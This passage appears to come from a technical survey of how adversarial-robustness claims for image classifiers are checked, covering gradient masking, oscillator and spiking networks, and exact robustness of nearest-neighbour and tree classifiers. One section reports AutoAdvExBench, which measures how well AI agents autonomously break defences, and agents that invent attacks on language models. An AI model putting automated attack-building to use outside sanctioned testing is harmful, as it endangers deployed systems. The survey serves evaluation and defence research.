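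On the first network, the new attack beat AutoAttack's final result after three steps. The paper's opening figure gives slightly different numbers, 56.80% and 26.42%, for what appears to be the same comparison, but both pairs show a drop of about 30 points.

Yu and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 conventionally trained without extra data at 80.24% clean accuracy and 51.06% robust accuracy. The first dummy-class network is 8.6 points better on clean images and about 21 points worse under attack. DUCAT exchanged robust accuracy for clean accuracy rather than removing the trade-off between them, and AutoAttack did not detect the loss of robustness.

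### Ensemble everything everywhere: many resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 paper by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that feeds the network copies of an image at several resolutions, with random noise and small random shifts. The defence takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one, and combines them with a rule that keeps any single layer from dominating. An attack should then have to work against many partly independent views of the same image. Attacks on the network produced patterns that people could recognise as the target class, which seemed to show that its gradients were meaningful.

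Jie Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the defence later that year and found severe gradient masking, caused by its randomness and its rule for combining predictions. They used standard adaptive techniques at 8/255 to lower robust accuracy from 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100. The network's recognisable attack patterns had not been evidence of robustness. RobustBench bans random classifiers from its standard leaderboard, so a high AutoAttack score would not have earned this network a place there.

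### Signs that a score is too high

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, Square Attack usually trails the best gradient attack by several points, but it led by 2 points on the neural ODE network and by 12 on the k-Winners-Take-All DenseNet. In both cases, the gradient attack fell behind because of problems with the network's gradients. The comparison is informative only if the black-box attack queries the network directly. Xiao and colleagues used a weaker transfer test, which did not reveal the problem.

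Transfer attacks are much more useful when the adversarial images are made on a network similar to the target. Anyone who adds a component to an existing network can use the network without the component. Making adversarial images on that network and testing them on the modified one takes little extra work, and it was enough to reverse the ranking of the ODE network and its base.

The score should also level off as the attacker tries harder. Small declines are normal, but the k-Winners-Take-All network's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attack was restarted from more starting points, which showed that the earlier search was far from finished. Tramèr and colleagues note that such restarts can often lower accuracy by ten points or more, but the network's original evaluation did not use them. If the loss swings up and down during a single run, the attack is finding errors by luck.

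These checks would not necessarily expose a dummy-class defence, because AutoAttack can maximise its loss perfectly and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. The usual loss is not consistent for the attacked cat above, because lowering the "cat" logit raises the loss without bringing the system any closer to a wrong answer. An evaluator can find this fault without running anything, by checking whether the highest possible loss would guarantee an error.

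Automatic warnings can also miss a problem. RobustBench's flag for unreliable AutoAttack scores is not set for either MeanSparse network, even though BPDA lowered their scores by 2.2 and 3.1 points. The best clue was an operator in the networks' design that has zero gradient in the region where values most often fall.

### Can AI agents do the re-evaluation?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can choose and write such attacks on their own.

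The benchmark began with 612,495 papers, which were narrowed down to 211 diverse defences with public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 tidier ones from a teaching course. An agent receives a defence's code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the bound. There is no limit on computing time or the number of attempts. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

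General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that gets the classifier running, makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack and extends that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the agent completed these four tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research implementations, respectively, so much of the difficulty came before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain. When gradients existed but pointed in unhelpful directions, the agent never found the right fix.

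The final version of the benchmark, from July 2025, has higher scores. In it, Carlini and colleagues report the following success rates.

| Attacker | Teaching code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models performed almost equally well on teaching code, but the newer one broke more than twice as many defences in research code, so most of the progress didn't show up in the tidy teaching exercises.

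Even a perfect attacker probably couldn't score 100% on AutoAdvExBench, because the collection includes some adversarially trained networks, and a good one keeps more than half its clean accuracy under attack. The benchmark also misses smaller corrections to a network's reported accuracy because of its success threshold. The attacks that lowered the neural ODE network to 64.20% and the larger MeanSparse network to 73.10% would both count as failures, since half of each network's clean accuracy is about 47%. Yet those attacks changed which network ranked higher, so an agent could do well on the benchmark without being able to check a leaderboard.

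No AutoAdvExBench scores appear to have been published for models released in 2026. The benchmark's online results viewer, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The closest recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly proposed, coded and tested white-box attacks without human help, and produced algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. A large library of attacks on image classifiers already exists, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current agents could do.

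## Brain-inspired networks: oscillators, spiking neurons and cortex-like layers

Nearly every network near the top of RobustBench gets its robustness from adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers working on brain-inspired designs hypothesise that a network with a structure closer to the brain's could resist attacks without being trained on attacked images. They have tried oscillators that synchronise, a fixed first layer modelled on the visual cortex, and spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses.

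The highest score comes from Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), which Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. At an l-infinity bound of 8/255, OPL scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71% and 42.66% for the best networks on RobustBench. Habibi and colleagues estimate that training OPL took about 4 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, 358 times fewer than the CIFAR-10 leader needed. But they used a different test from the leaderboard's, and one of their checks indicates that OPL's score is too high.

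### Oscillators that pull on one another

OPL is built on AKOrN, a network that Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. The name refers to the Kuramoto model, which describes how oscillators fall into step. Each oscillator i has an angle θ_i that changes at the rate

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here ω_i is the oscillator's natural speed and J_ij is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive J_ij pulls the two angles together, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite angles. If two oscillators have the same natural speed, a connection strength of 1 and angles 0.5 radians apart, each turns towards the other at sin(0.5), or about 0.48 radians per unit of time, and this rate falls as the gap closes.

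AKOrN replaces each angle with an arrow x_i of length 1 in N dimensions. With N = 2, the arrow is like the hand of a clock. One update is

Δx_i = Ω_i x_i + Proj_i(c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j)

new x_i = (x_i + γΔx_i) / ‖x_i + γΔx_i‖

The term Ω_i x_i is the arrow's own rotation. The vector c_i comes from the image, by way of the previous layer, and pulls the arrow in a fixed direction. The sum is the pull of other arrows through learned connections J_ij, which are ordinary convolutional filters in the convolutional version. Proj_i keeps only the part of the pull perpendicular to the arrow. The second line takes a step of size γ and restores the arrow's length to 1.

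The convolutional AKOrN has three blocks, each of which applies three such updates. At the end of a block, the network forms weighted sums of the arrows and passes on the length of each sum. Arrows can add up to a long sum if they point in similar directions instead of cancelling out.

Habibi and colleagues argue that this coupling should help against attacks, because if a change to the image disturbs some oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back. However, an l-infinity attack can change every colour value at once, so it can disturb the neighbours too.

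### Robustness that vanishes with small design changes

Miyato and colleagues tested AKOrN on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 8/255, averaging gradients over the network's random choices. None of these networks had adversarial training.

| Network | N | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 94.41% | 0.00% |
| Repeated convolutions without oscillators | none | 93.46% | 0.00% |
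| AKOrN, convolution only | 2 | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| AKOrN, attention in the last block | 2 | 91.23% | 51.56% |
| AKOrN, attention in the last block | 4 | 93.51% | 0.00% |

Repeating a convolution several times does not make a network as robust as an AKOrN, and neither does training with noise. A ResNet trained on noisy images had 83.9% clean accuracy and 25.5% robust accuracy, while an AKOrN with similar clean accuracy (84.6%) had 64.9% robust accuracy.

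Changing N from 2 to 4 eliminated AKOrN's robustness. Removing the projection did too, raising clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.9% but cutting robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1%. The second result is surprising because the projection affects only how far an arrow turns in each update, not which way.

A simple calculation suggests one way this could happen. Suppose an arrow is 1° away from the direction of a pull ten times its own length, the step size γ is 1, and the arrow has no rotation of its own. Without the projection, one update brings the arrow to within about 0.1° of the pull's direction. With the projection, the arrow turns almost 10° and overshoots by 9°. The next update leaves it 48° away. If the pulls in a trained network are this strong, tiny differences grow from one update to the next, and a gradient would poorly predict the effect of a larger change. The network would then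 have masked gradients, and its robust accuracy could be much lower than 64.9%.

Miyato and colleagues observed that oscillators with N = 2 were noisy, with states that fluctuated between consecutive updates. They also found that N = 2 performed poorly on other tasks, solving 0.3% of standard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 100% for N = 4. They think the strong regularity of the N = 2 network helps robustness, but say that explaining it needs further work. It remains untested whether the fluctuations prevent adversarial examples or only make them harder to find.

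### Predictive pretraining

OPL adds a stage of training without labels before AKOrN learns to classify. *Neuroscience-Inspired Encoding and Learning* had already combined AKOrN with a similar method for use on small, noisy datasets such as brain scans. OPL uses X-PhiNet, whose structure comes from a theory of how the hippocampus predicts upcoming signals.

1. Make two randomly altered copies of the image.
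2. Use the encoder, here AKOrN, to turn the original and the copies into lists of features: z for the original, and z₁ and z₂ for the copies.
3. Use a small predictor network to turn z₁ into a guess h₁ at z₂, and z₂ into a guess h₂ at z₁.
4. Use another small network to turn h₁ and h₂ into y₁ and y₂, two guesses at z.

Apart from weights on its parts, the main loss for one image is

−½[cos(h₁, z₂) + cos(h₂, z₁)] + ½[‖y₁ − z‖² + ‖y₂ − z‖²]

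The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction, so better guesses lower the loss. Training treats the targets as fixed and adjusts only the guesses. After each update, the weights of a second copy of the encoder move 1% of the way towards those of the first, which keeps them steadier. Habibi and colleagues keep this second copy, add a classification layer and train the result on labelled images. Each stage lasts 400 epochs.

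They separated the contributions of the oscillators and the pretraining on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN, N = 2 | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| OPL, N = 2 | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| OPL, N = 4 | 92.06% | 0.03% |

Predictive pretraining did not help an ordinary network but appeared to add 11.65 points to AKOrN. The benefit depends on the pretraining method. With SimSiam, a simpler relative of X-PhiNet, AKOrN reached 74.80%. With BYOL, it reached 58.57% after 200 epochs of pretraining and 46.15% after 400, both lower than with no pretraining.

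Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators (N = 2) are so tightly coupled that individual features cannot shift in the direction an attack needs, and that four dimensions give features enough freedom to shift that way. Masked gradients at N = 2 would also produce these results.

The 76.63% is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. But in a wider search over settings, two runs with identical listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. The less robust run had the higher clean accuracy, 89.61% compared with 87.91%. Either the two runs differed in some unlisted setting, or a network can lose most of its robustness by chance.

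### OPL's checks for gradient masking

OPL's oscillators start in random directions each time it classifies an image, so its gradients are random too. The main test was the randomised version of AutoAttack, which runs APGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses and here averages 20 gradients at each step. Averaging should overcome masking caused by the random starting directions, if 20 samples are enough. It would not correct a gradient that is misleading for every starting direction, because the average would be misleading too. The k-Winners-Take-All network had misleading gradients of this kind.

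Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with increasing numbers of steps. Accuracy fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 77.90% with 20, 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100. They take the steady fall as a sign of informative gradients, but it shows only that the gradients carry some information. Accuracy that stayed flat from the start could indicate that the attack was making no progress. Under l2 attacks at a bound of 0.5, accuracy was almost flat, falling from 82.32% to 82.11%.

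Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 81.81% of images correctly classified, more than the gradient attacks did, as is normal. But Square Attack compares the network's scores to determine whether to keep each change, and OPL's scores vary between queries even for the same image. This random variation can make the search keep or reject the wrong changes, so this check is weaker for OPL than for a deterministic network.

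The most worrying result came from the transfer test, in which adversarial images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 did more damage to OPL than direct attacks did, a sign of masked gradients. The transferred images lowered OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, about six points below the result of the main test. Under l2 attacks, they lowered it to 78.52%, compared with 82.11% for direct PGD.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower OPL's score further. Their transfer result already limits the tested network's robust accuracy to at most about 70.6%, below the leaderboard's best. The benefit of pretraining is also in doubt, because OPL was only 3.5 points ahead of AKOrN under the transferred l-infinity attack and was already 1.8 points ahead on clean images. Pretraining may have made the direct attack less effective as well as making the network somewhat more robust.

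OPL also stayed more accurate than the other networks in the ablation as random noise increased. This is useful for judging performance on noisy images, but is little help in checking for masking, because random noise is a very weak attack. All the l-infinity tests used a bound of 8/255, so they don't show whether accuracy falls to zero, as it should, when the attacker can change the image without limit.

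Even a complete set of such checks can miss masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds learned noise to a network's weights. The defence had passed the five usual checks derived from Athalye and colleagues' work. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, it seemed to raise a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients per step, the defended network's accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without the defence. They warn that averaging may also miss some cases.

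### Random and fixed starting states

Habibi and colleagues also trained an OPL network with fixed starting states, which gives the same answer every time. It had 85.25% clean accuracy and 76.81% robust accuracy, compared with 84.60% and 76.08% for the closest randomised run (N = 2). The comparison isn't exact because the two runs used different pretraining settings. Random starting directions are therefore not necessary for a high score, and any masking in the fixed version must come from something else, perhaps the repeated updates.

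Neither score is comparable with those on the RobustBench leaderboard, which excludes randomised classifiers and uses four attacks in its standard test. The randomised version and the fixed version, which scored 76.81%, were both tested with the same two attacks. Habibi and colleagues compare OPL mainly with other randomised defences, the best of which, DiffPure, has a reported score of 71.29%.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of randomised systems by a wide margin. In Boytsov (2025), an ensemble that chose among networks at random kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

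Nobody outside the two teams appears to have published a re-evaluation of AKOrN or OPL. Habibi and colleagues' figure of 64.98% for AKOrN is close to the 64.9% in one of Miyato and colleagues' experiments, but both come from similar attacks, which could share the same weakness. A better test would be to compute adversarial images on the N = 4 version, which has almost the same design and is easy to attack, and try them on the N = 2 version. A similar transfer erased the stable neural ODE network's apparent gain. Evaluators could also run all four standard attacks on the fixed version, or average its gradients over random points near the image. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that attackers have used such sampling against defences that mask gradients without randomness.

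### VOneNet: a fixed model of the visual cortex

VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the first layers of a convolutional network with a model of V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to process images. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes this front end, which starts with Gabor filters that respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation in a small area. The filters' properties come from measurements of real neurons and stay fixed during training. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The front end then adds random noise that grows with the signal, as it does in neurons.

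The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) calls the resulting gain in adversarial robustness remarkable. It also reports that removing VOneNet's filters for fine stripes makes the network less robust to white-box attacks but more robust to blur.

The gain may not come from the resemblance to a brain. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) replaced the V1 model with a wavelet scattering transform, a standard mathematical tool that also filters an image at several scales and orientations, and added plain Gaussian noise. The resulting model was much more robust than the models that rely on data from monkeys. Fixed filters and noise may therefore account for most of VOneNet's advantage against attacks. For corruptions such as blur, however, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) concludes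 that matching the properties of real V1 neurons does matter.

The noise also makes VOneNet's output vary for the same image, so an attack has to average over the noise. The 2024 work on pre-cortical vision removed the noise when it adapted VOneNet to smaller images, which makes it easier to test the effect of the filters alone.

### Spiking networks and the choice of surrogate

A spiking neuron adds up its input over time in a quantity called the membrane potential, part of which may leak away. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. Its output at any moment is 1 or 0, so a small change to the image usually doesn't change the output. For example, if the threshold is 1, raising the potential by 0.03 produces a spike when the potential is 0.98 but not when it is 0.60.

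The gradient through this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Training programs therefore use a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smooth curve that replaces the step during the backward pass. Attackers have to do the same, much as they use BPDA against a network that rounds its input. Many curves are available, and one that trains a network well may work poorly for attacking it.

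*Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogate gradients on several spiking networks and found that the choice greatly affected the attack's success. The least effective surrogate varied between experiments. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) reports that, under a one-step attack that used the training surrogate, its own network kept 53.61% accuracy and an earlier defence, SNN-RAT, kept 45.01%. Changing the surrogate's shape or settings produced stronger attacks on both. The paper warns that the usual test can make spiking networks look more robust than conventional ones when they aren't.

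A stronger test attacks each image using several surrogates and counts the image as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds, though an untried surrogate might still do better. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) uses this test with FGSM, PGD and both versions of APGD, and adds Square Attack, which needs no surrogate.

The evidence that spikes alone make a network robust is mixed. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one spiking family, SEW-ResNet, matched several leading defences without any added defence, while another, Spiking-ResNet, did not. The paper attributes the difference to sparse gradients, meaning that most entries of the gradient with respect to the image are zero, and cites theory that sparser gradients limit an attack's effect. It measured the size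 of the gradients to check for gradient masking. But the attacker sees only a surrogate gradient, and zeros in it can also mean that the surrogate misses changes to the image that would fool the network. Networks with sparser gradients were also less accurate on clean images.

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an undefended spiking network had 5.92% accuracy under FGSM, the weakest of the standard gradient attacks. It attributes this to neurons whose potential is close to the threshold, where a tiny change can create or remove a spike. Its defense pushes potentials away from the threshold during training and adds noise to the neurons. This reduced the number of neurons close to the threshold by 40% and improved accuracy under attack. The noise makes evaluation harder, because an attacker must average over random spikes as well as find a good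 surrogate.

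## Decision trees, nearest neighbours and kernel machines

Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers change their output in steps, so PGD has no gradient to follow. RobustBench's gradient rule also excludes ordinary trees from its leaderboard. But these classifiers are simpler than neural networks, and for many of them a program can calculate the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. This gives the true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound and a certificate only a lower bound.

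Most of this work uses MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. Both are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10.

### The exact radius for a nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) stores its training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one, usually by Euclidean distance. Suppose it stores just two images, a from the correct class and b from a rival class. The new image x is at distance d_own from a and d_rival from b, and a and b are a distance D apart. An attack succeeds once the altered image is at least as close to b as to a:

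‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖²

Expanding both sides cancels the ‖δ‖² terms and leaves

δ · (b − a) ≥ (d_rival² − d_own²) / 2

The shortest δ that satisfies this points in the direction from a to b, so its length is

radius = (d_rival² − d_own²) / (2D)

With d_own = 3, d_rival = 5 and D = 6, the radius is (25 − 9)/12, or about 1.33. An attacker moving straight towards the rival image would have to travel 1.54 before the label changed. The triangle inequality alone gives a cruder guarantee of half the difference between the two distances, here (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

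A real classifier stores many images of each class. The attacked image gets a rival's label only if it is closer to that rival than to every stored image of the correct class, and each of those images adds one inequality like the one above. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a quadratic program, a standard problem of minimising a squared length subject to linear inequalities. Solving one program per rival and taking the shortest solution gives the exact radius.

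On MNIST that means about 54,000 programs for each test image. Most are unnecessary, because the two-image formula already gives a lower limit for each rival. The change has to satisfy all the inequalities, so it can't be shorter than the largest radius any one of them requires. If that limit exceeds the length of the shortest change found so far, there is no need to solve that rival's program. Wang and colleagues sorted the rivals by distance and skipped programs in this way, which left an average of 2.53 to solve.

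The exact radius on 100 MNIST images averaged 1.49. An attack that moved straight towards a nearby example of another class needed an average perturbation of 1.85, and one that used gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier needed 1.62. Estimates based on these attacks would have been too high by 24% and 8%, respectively.

The exact robustness radius is harder to compute when several neighbours vote, because the number of possible winning groups grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. In that case, Wang and colleagues could only compute lower and upper bounds. For a classifier that tells 8 from 0, their bounds on the average radius were 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour, and 2.18 and 3.79 with nine.

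They also compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network under l-infinity changes of up to 0.1, which require linear programs instead of quadratic ones. On MNIST, 1-NN classified 96.6% of clean images correctly and exactly 72.9% under attack. The network classified 98.9% of clean images correctly and at most 18.3% under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN led by only 21.8% to 18.2% under attack, and its clean accuracy was 14 points lower than the network's.

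The network appears to have had no robust training, so it was a weak baseline. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) lists a network trained for certification that reaches 87.6% on MNIST at the same bound. It also gives 1-NN a score of 78.3%, higher than Wang and colleagues reported. Part of the difference probably comes from the limits on the attacker, since Voráček and Hein required attacked pixels to stay between 0 and 1 and Wang and colleagues did not.

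### Fewer stored images, and better proofs than networks

Voráček and Hein replaced the stored training images with 4,000 learned ones, called prototypes, and moved them during training to enlarge the radius around each training image. At an l2 bound of 1.58 on MNIST, exact robust accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 47.3% for 1-NN. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 97.3% for the prototype classifier and 96.9% for 1-NN.

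The best deterministic certificate for a neural network in their comparison covered 62.8% of images at that bound, so the prototypes set a record for provable accuracy. They may still be less robust than the network, which classified 81.9% of images correctly under an attack. The network's true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

A loose proof can understate a classifier's robustness. For an older prototype classifier, the developers certified 34.4% of images using the triangle inequality. Voráček and Hein computed the exact figure for the same kind of model and got 67.1%.

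Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, and the older prototype method reached only 48.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Voráček and Hein therefore tried LPIPS, which measures visual similarity by comparing two images' features in a fixed AlexNet, and clean accuracy rose to 80.3%. They certified 40.5% of images against changes of limited LPIPS size, whereas a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to resist such changes had only 9.8% accuracy under attack.

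The certificate limits the change in AlexNet's features, but AlexNet is easy to fool. Under ordinary l-infinity attacks on the pixels, accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The stable neural ODE block had the same weakness.

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018, compares an image's features at each layer of a network with those of the training images and bases its answer on the labels of the nearest ones. They reported promising resistance to attack. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced the abrupt choice of neighbours with a smooth approximation and attacked it using gradient descent. Their attack found adversarial examples on MNIST and did much better than the adaptive attack that Papernot and McDaniel had tried. They had no exact solver for this hybrid of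 a network and nearest neighbours, so its true robustness remains unknown.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that replacing a network's final fully connected layer with a distance-based rule can change its robustness substantially. Accuracy can stay almost the same. On ImageNet, a network that compares features with one centre per class scored 77.31%, while its fully connected counterpart scored 77.52%. But nobody can compute the exact smallest pixel change that alters a large network's prediction, so robustness claims for these hybrids still depend on attacks.

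### Finding the smallest change that flips a vote

A decision tree is a chain of threshold tests, such as whether pixel 300 is brighter than 0.5. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and uses the sign of the total to choose between two classes.

Suppose that pixel p has the value 0.40, pixel q has the value 0.70, and an ensemble has three one-test trees.

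| Test | If true | If false | Result on the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.50 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| q < 0.62 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| p < 0.45 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The total is +4. Raising p to 0.45 or lowering q to just under 0.62 reduces it to +1, which doesn't flip the vote. Making both changes reduces it to −2, which does, and moves neither pixel by much more than 0.08. Raising p to 0.50 without changing q also gives −2, but requires a change of 0.10. The combined change is therefore the smallest in the l-infinity norm, while changing only p alters the fewest pixels.

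A thousand trees produce far too many combinations to check by hand. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if false, and each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the tree's path ends there. The solver minimises the size of the change under three kinds of constraint.

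1. Tests on the same pixel must agree. If p < 0.45 is true, p < 0.50 must be true as well.
2. Every tree must have exactly one active leaf, and it must match the results of the tests on its path.
3. The active leaves must add up to a total with the opposite sign.

The solver finds the smallest change, but it may take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input can give an ensemble's output a particular sign is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble.

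One study used 100 images of the digits 2 and 6 to compare seven kinds of classifier. Boosted trees (trees added one at a time, each correcting the total so far) and random forests (trees trained separately on random samples) made errors on at most 0.25% of clean test images. Yet they could be fooled by smaller changes than any of the other classifiers, under every norm tested. A neural network and a kernel machine looked harder to fool, but the researchers could attack them only with gradient descent and similar searches, which may have missed smaller changes. The comparison between tree ensembles and linear classifiers is more reliable, because a solver found the exact smallest change for both.

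### Training trees to resist

Kantchelian and colleagues tried adversarial training on boosted trees. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to fool the current ensemble, then trained on the altered images too. The final ensemble withstood changes to more pixels, but it became easier to fool with changes measured by the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest one reason adversarial training works poorly with boosting, which is that the early trees keep their weaknesses because boosting doesn't change them, whereas a neural network can adjust every weight in response to a new adversarial example.

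Chen and colleagues instead changed how a tree picks its tests. Normally, the training program tries many pixels and thresholds and keeps the test that best separates the classes. Their version keeps the test that best separates the classes after an attacker has moved training images within ε of the threshold to whichever side lowers the score most. In their ten-point example, one test has 80% accuracy, but all ten points lie within ε of its threshold, so an attacker can reduce the accuracy to 0%. Another test has 70% accuracy whatever the attacker does.

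Checking every combination of pushes would take too long. For boosted trees, the program compares only four cases, in which the nearby images all stay where they are, all go left, all go right or all swap sides. Checking these four was enough to raise the average l-infinity change needed to fool the trees from 0.072 to 0.373 on MNIST and from 0.049 to 0.156 on Fashion-MNIST, with no loss of clean accuracy.

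Those averages came from a gradient-free attack, which can overestimate robustness. On the digits 2 and 6, where Chen and colleagues could also run the exact solver, the attack needed an average change of 0.168 to fool ordinary trees, but the true minimum was 0.064. Many images can also be misclassified after changes much smaller than the average. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, tested Chen and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST trees with an exact solver and found that the trees misclassified 65.1% of test images at ε = 0.1, well below the reported average of 0.156.

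Andriushchenko and Hein trained tree ensembles using a certificate of robustness. The certificate is simplest to compute for stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump depends on one pixel, so a program can find the most damaging value of each pixel separately and add up the results to get the exact worst case. For deeper trees, the program finds the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and adds up the leaves' values. This total may be too pessimistic, because one tree's worst leaf may require a pixel to be brighter while another's requires the same pixel to be darker. If the total still favours the correct class, the image is safe. During training, each new tree is fitted to minimise the loss under this total.

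The table gives accuracies converted from their reported errors, all under l-infinity changes. For each convolutional network (CNN), it also gives the method used to train for certification.

| Data and ε | Classifier | Clean | Under attack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Robust trees | 97.32% | 87.54% | 87.54% |
| | CNN, linear relaxation | 86.48% | 73.84% | 73.08% |
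| | CNN, stable ReLUs | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% |
| | CNN, interval bounds | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Robust trees | 85.85% | 76.83% | 76.83% |
| | CNN, linear relaxation | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| | CNN, large linear regions | 85.50% | 73.40% | 69.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust trees | 41.54% | 25.31% | 25.31% |
| | CNN, linear relaxation | 28.67% | not reported | 21.78% |
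| | CNN, stable ReLUs | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |
| | CNN, learned verifier | 40.62% | 32.32% | 29.21% |
| | CNN, interval bounds | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the trees are more robust than both networks, since their exact score exceeds the networks' upper bounds. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained with interval bounds is certainly more robust than the trees, while the network with stable ReLUs could be more or less robust than they are. The trees have a higher certified score than the stable-ReLU network on both datasets, but that may only mean that trees are easier to certify.

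The exact MNIST score took a solver 5.5 days. The quick certificate took 4.6 seconds and guaranteed 84.2%, only 3.3 points less.

Newer work on trees mostly concerns security records rather than images. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses the mixed-integer solver as its strongest attacker, partly because it can minimise any linear measure of cost. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) relies on Square Attack. Adding examples from that attack to the training data for a phishing detector built with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, raised the detector's robustness index from 0.372 to 0.755. Square Attack can miss adversarial examples for trees, as it can for networks, so these figures are less reliable than the solver's.

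### Kernel machines and fading confidence

A kernel machine compares an image with stored examples and adds up their weighted influence. With the common radial-basis function (RBF), the score for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here x_l is a stored example, α_kl is its learned weight for the class, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Kantchelian and colleagues used γ = 0.04. With that value, the exponential falls from 1 at distance zero to 0.37 at distance 5 and 0.02 at distance 10. An attacker who shifts all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 moves it a distance of 7, which cuts the exponential for an identical stored example from 1 to 0.14.

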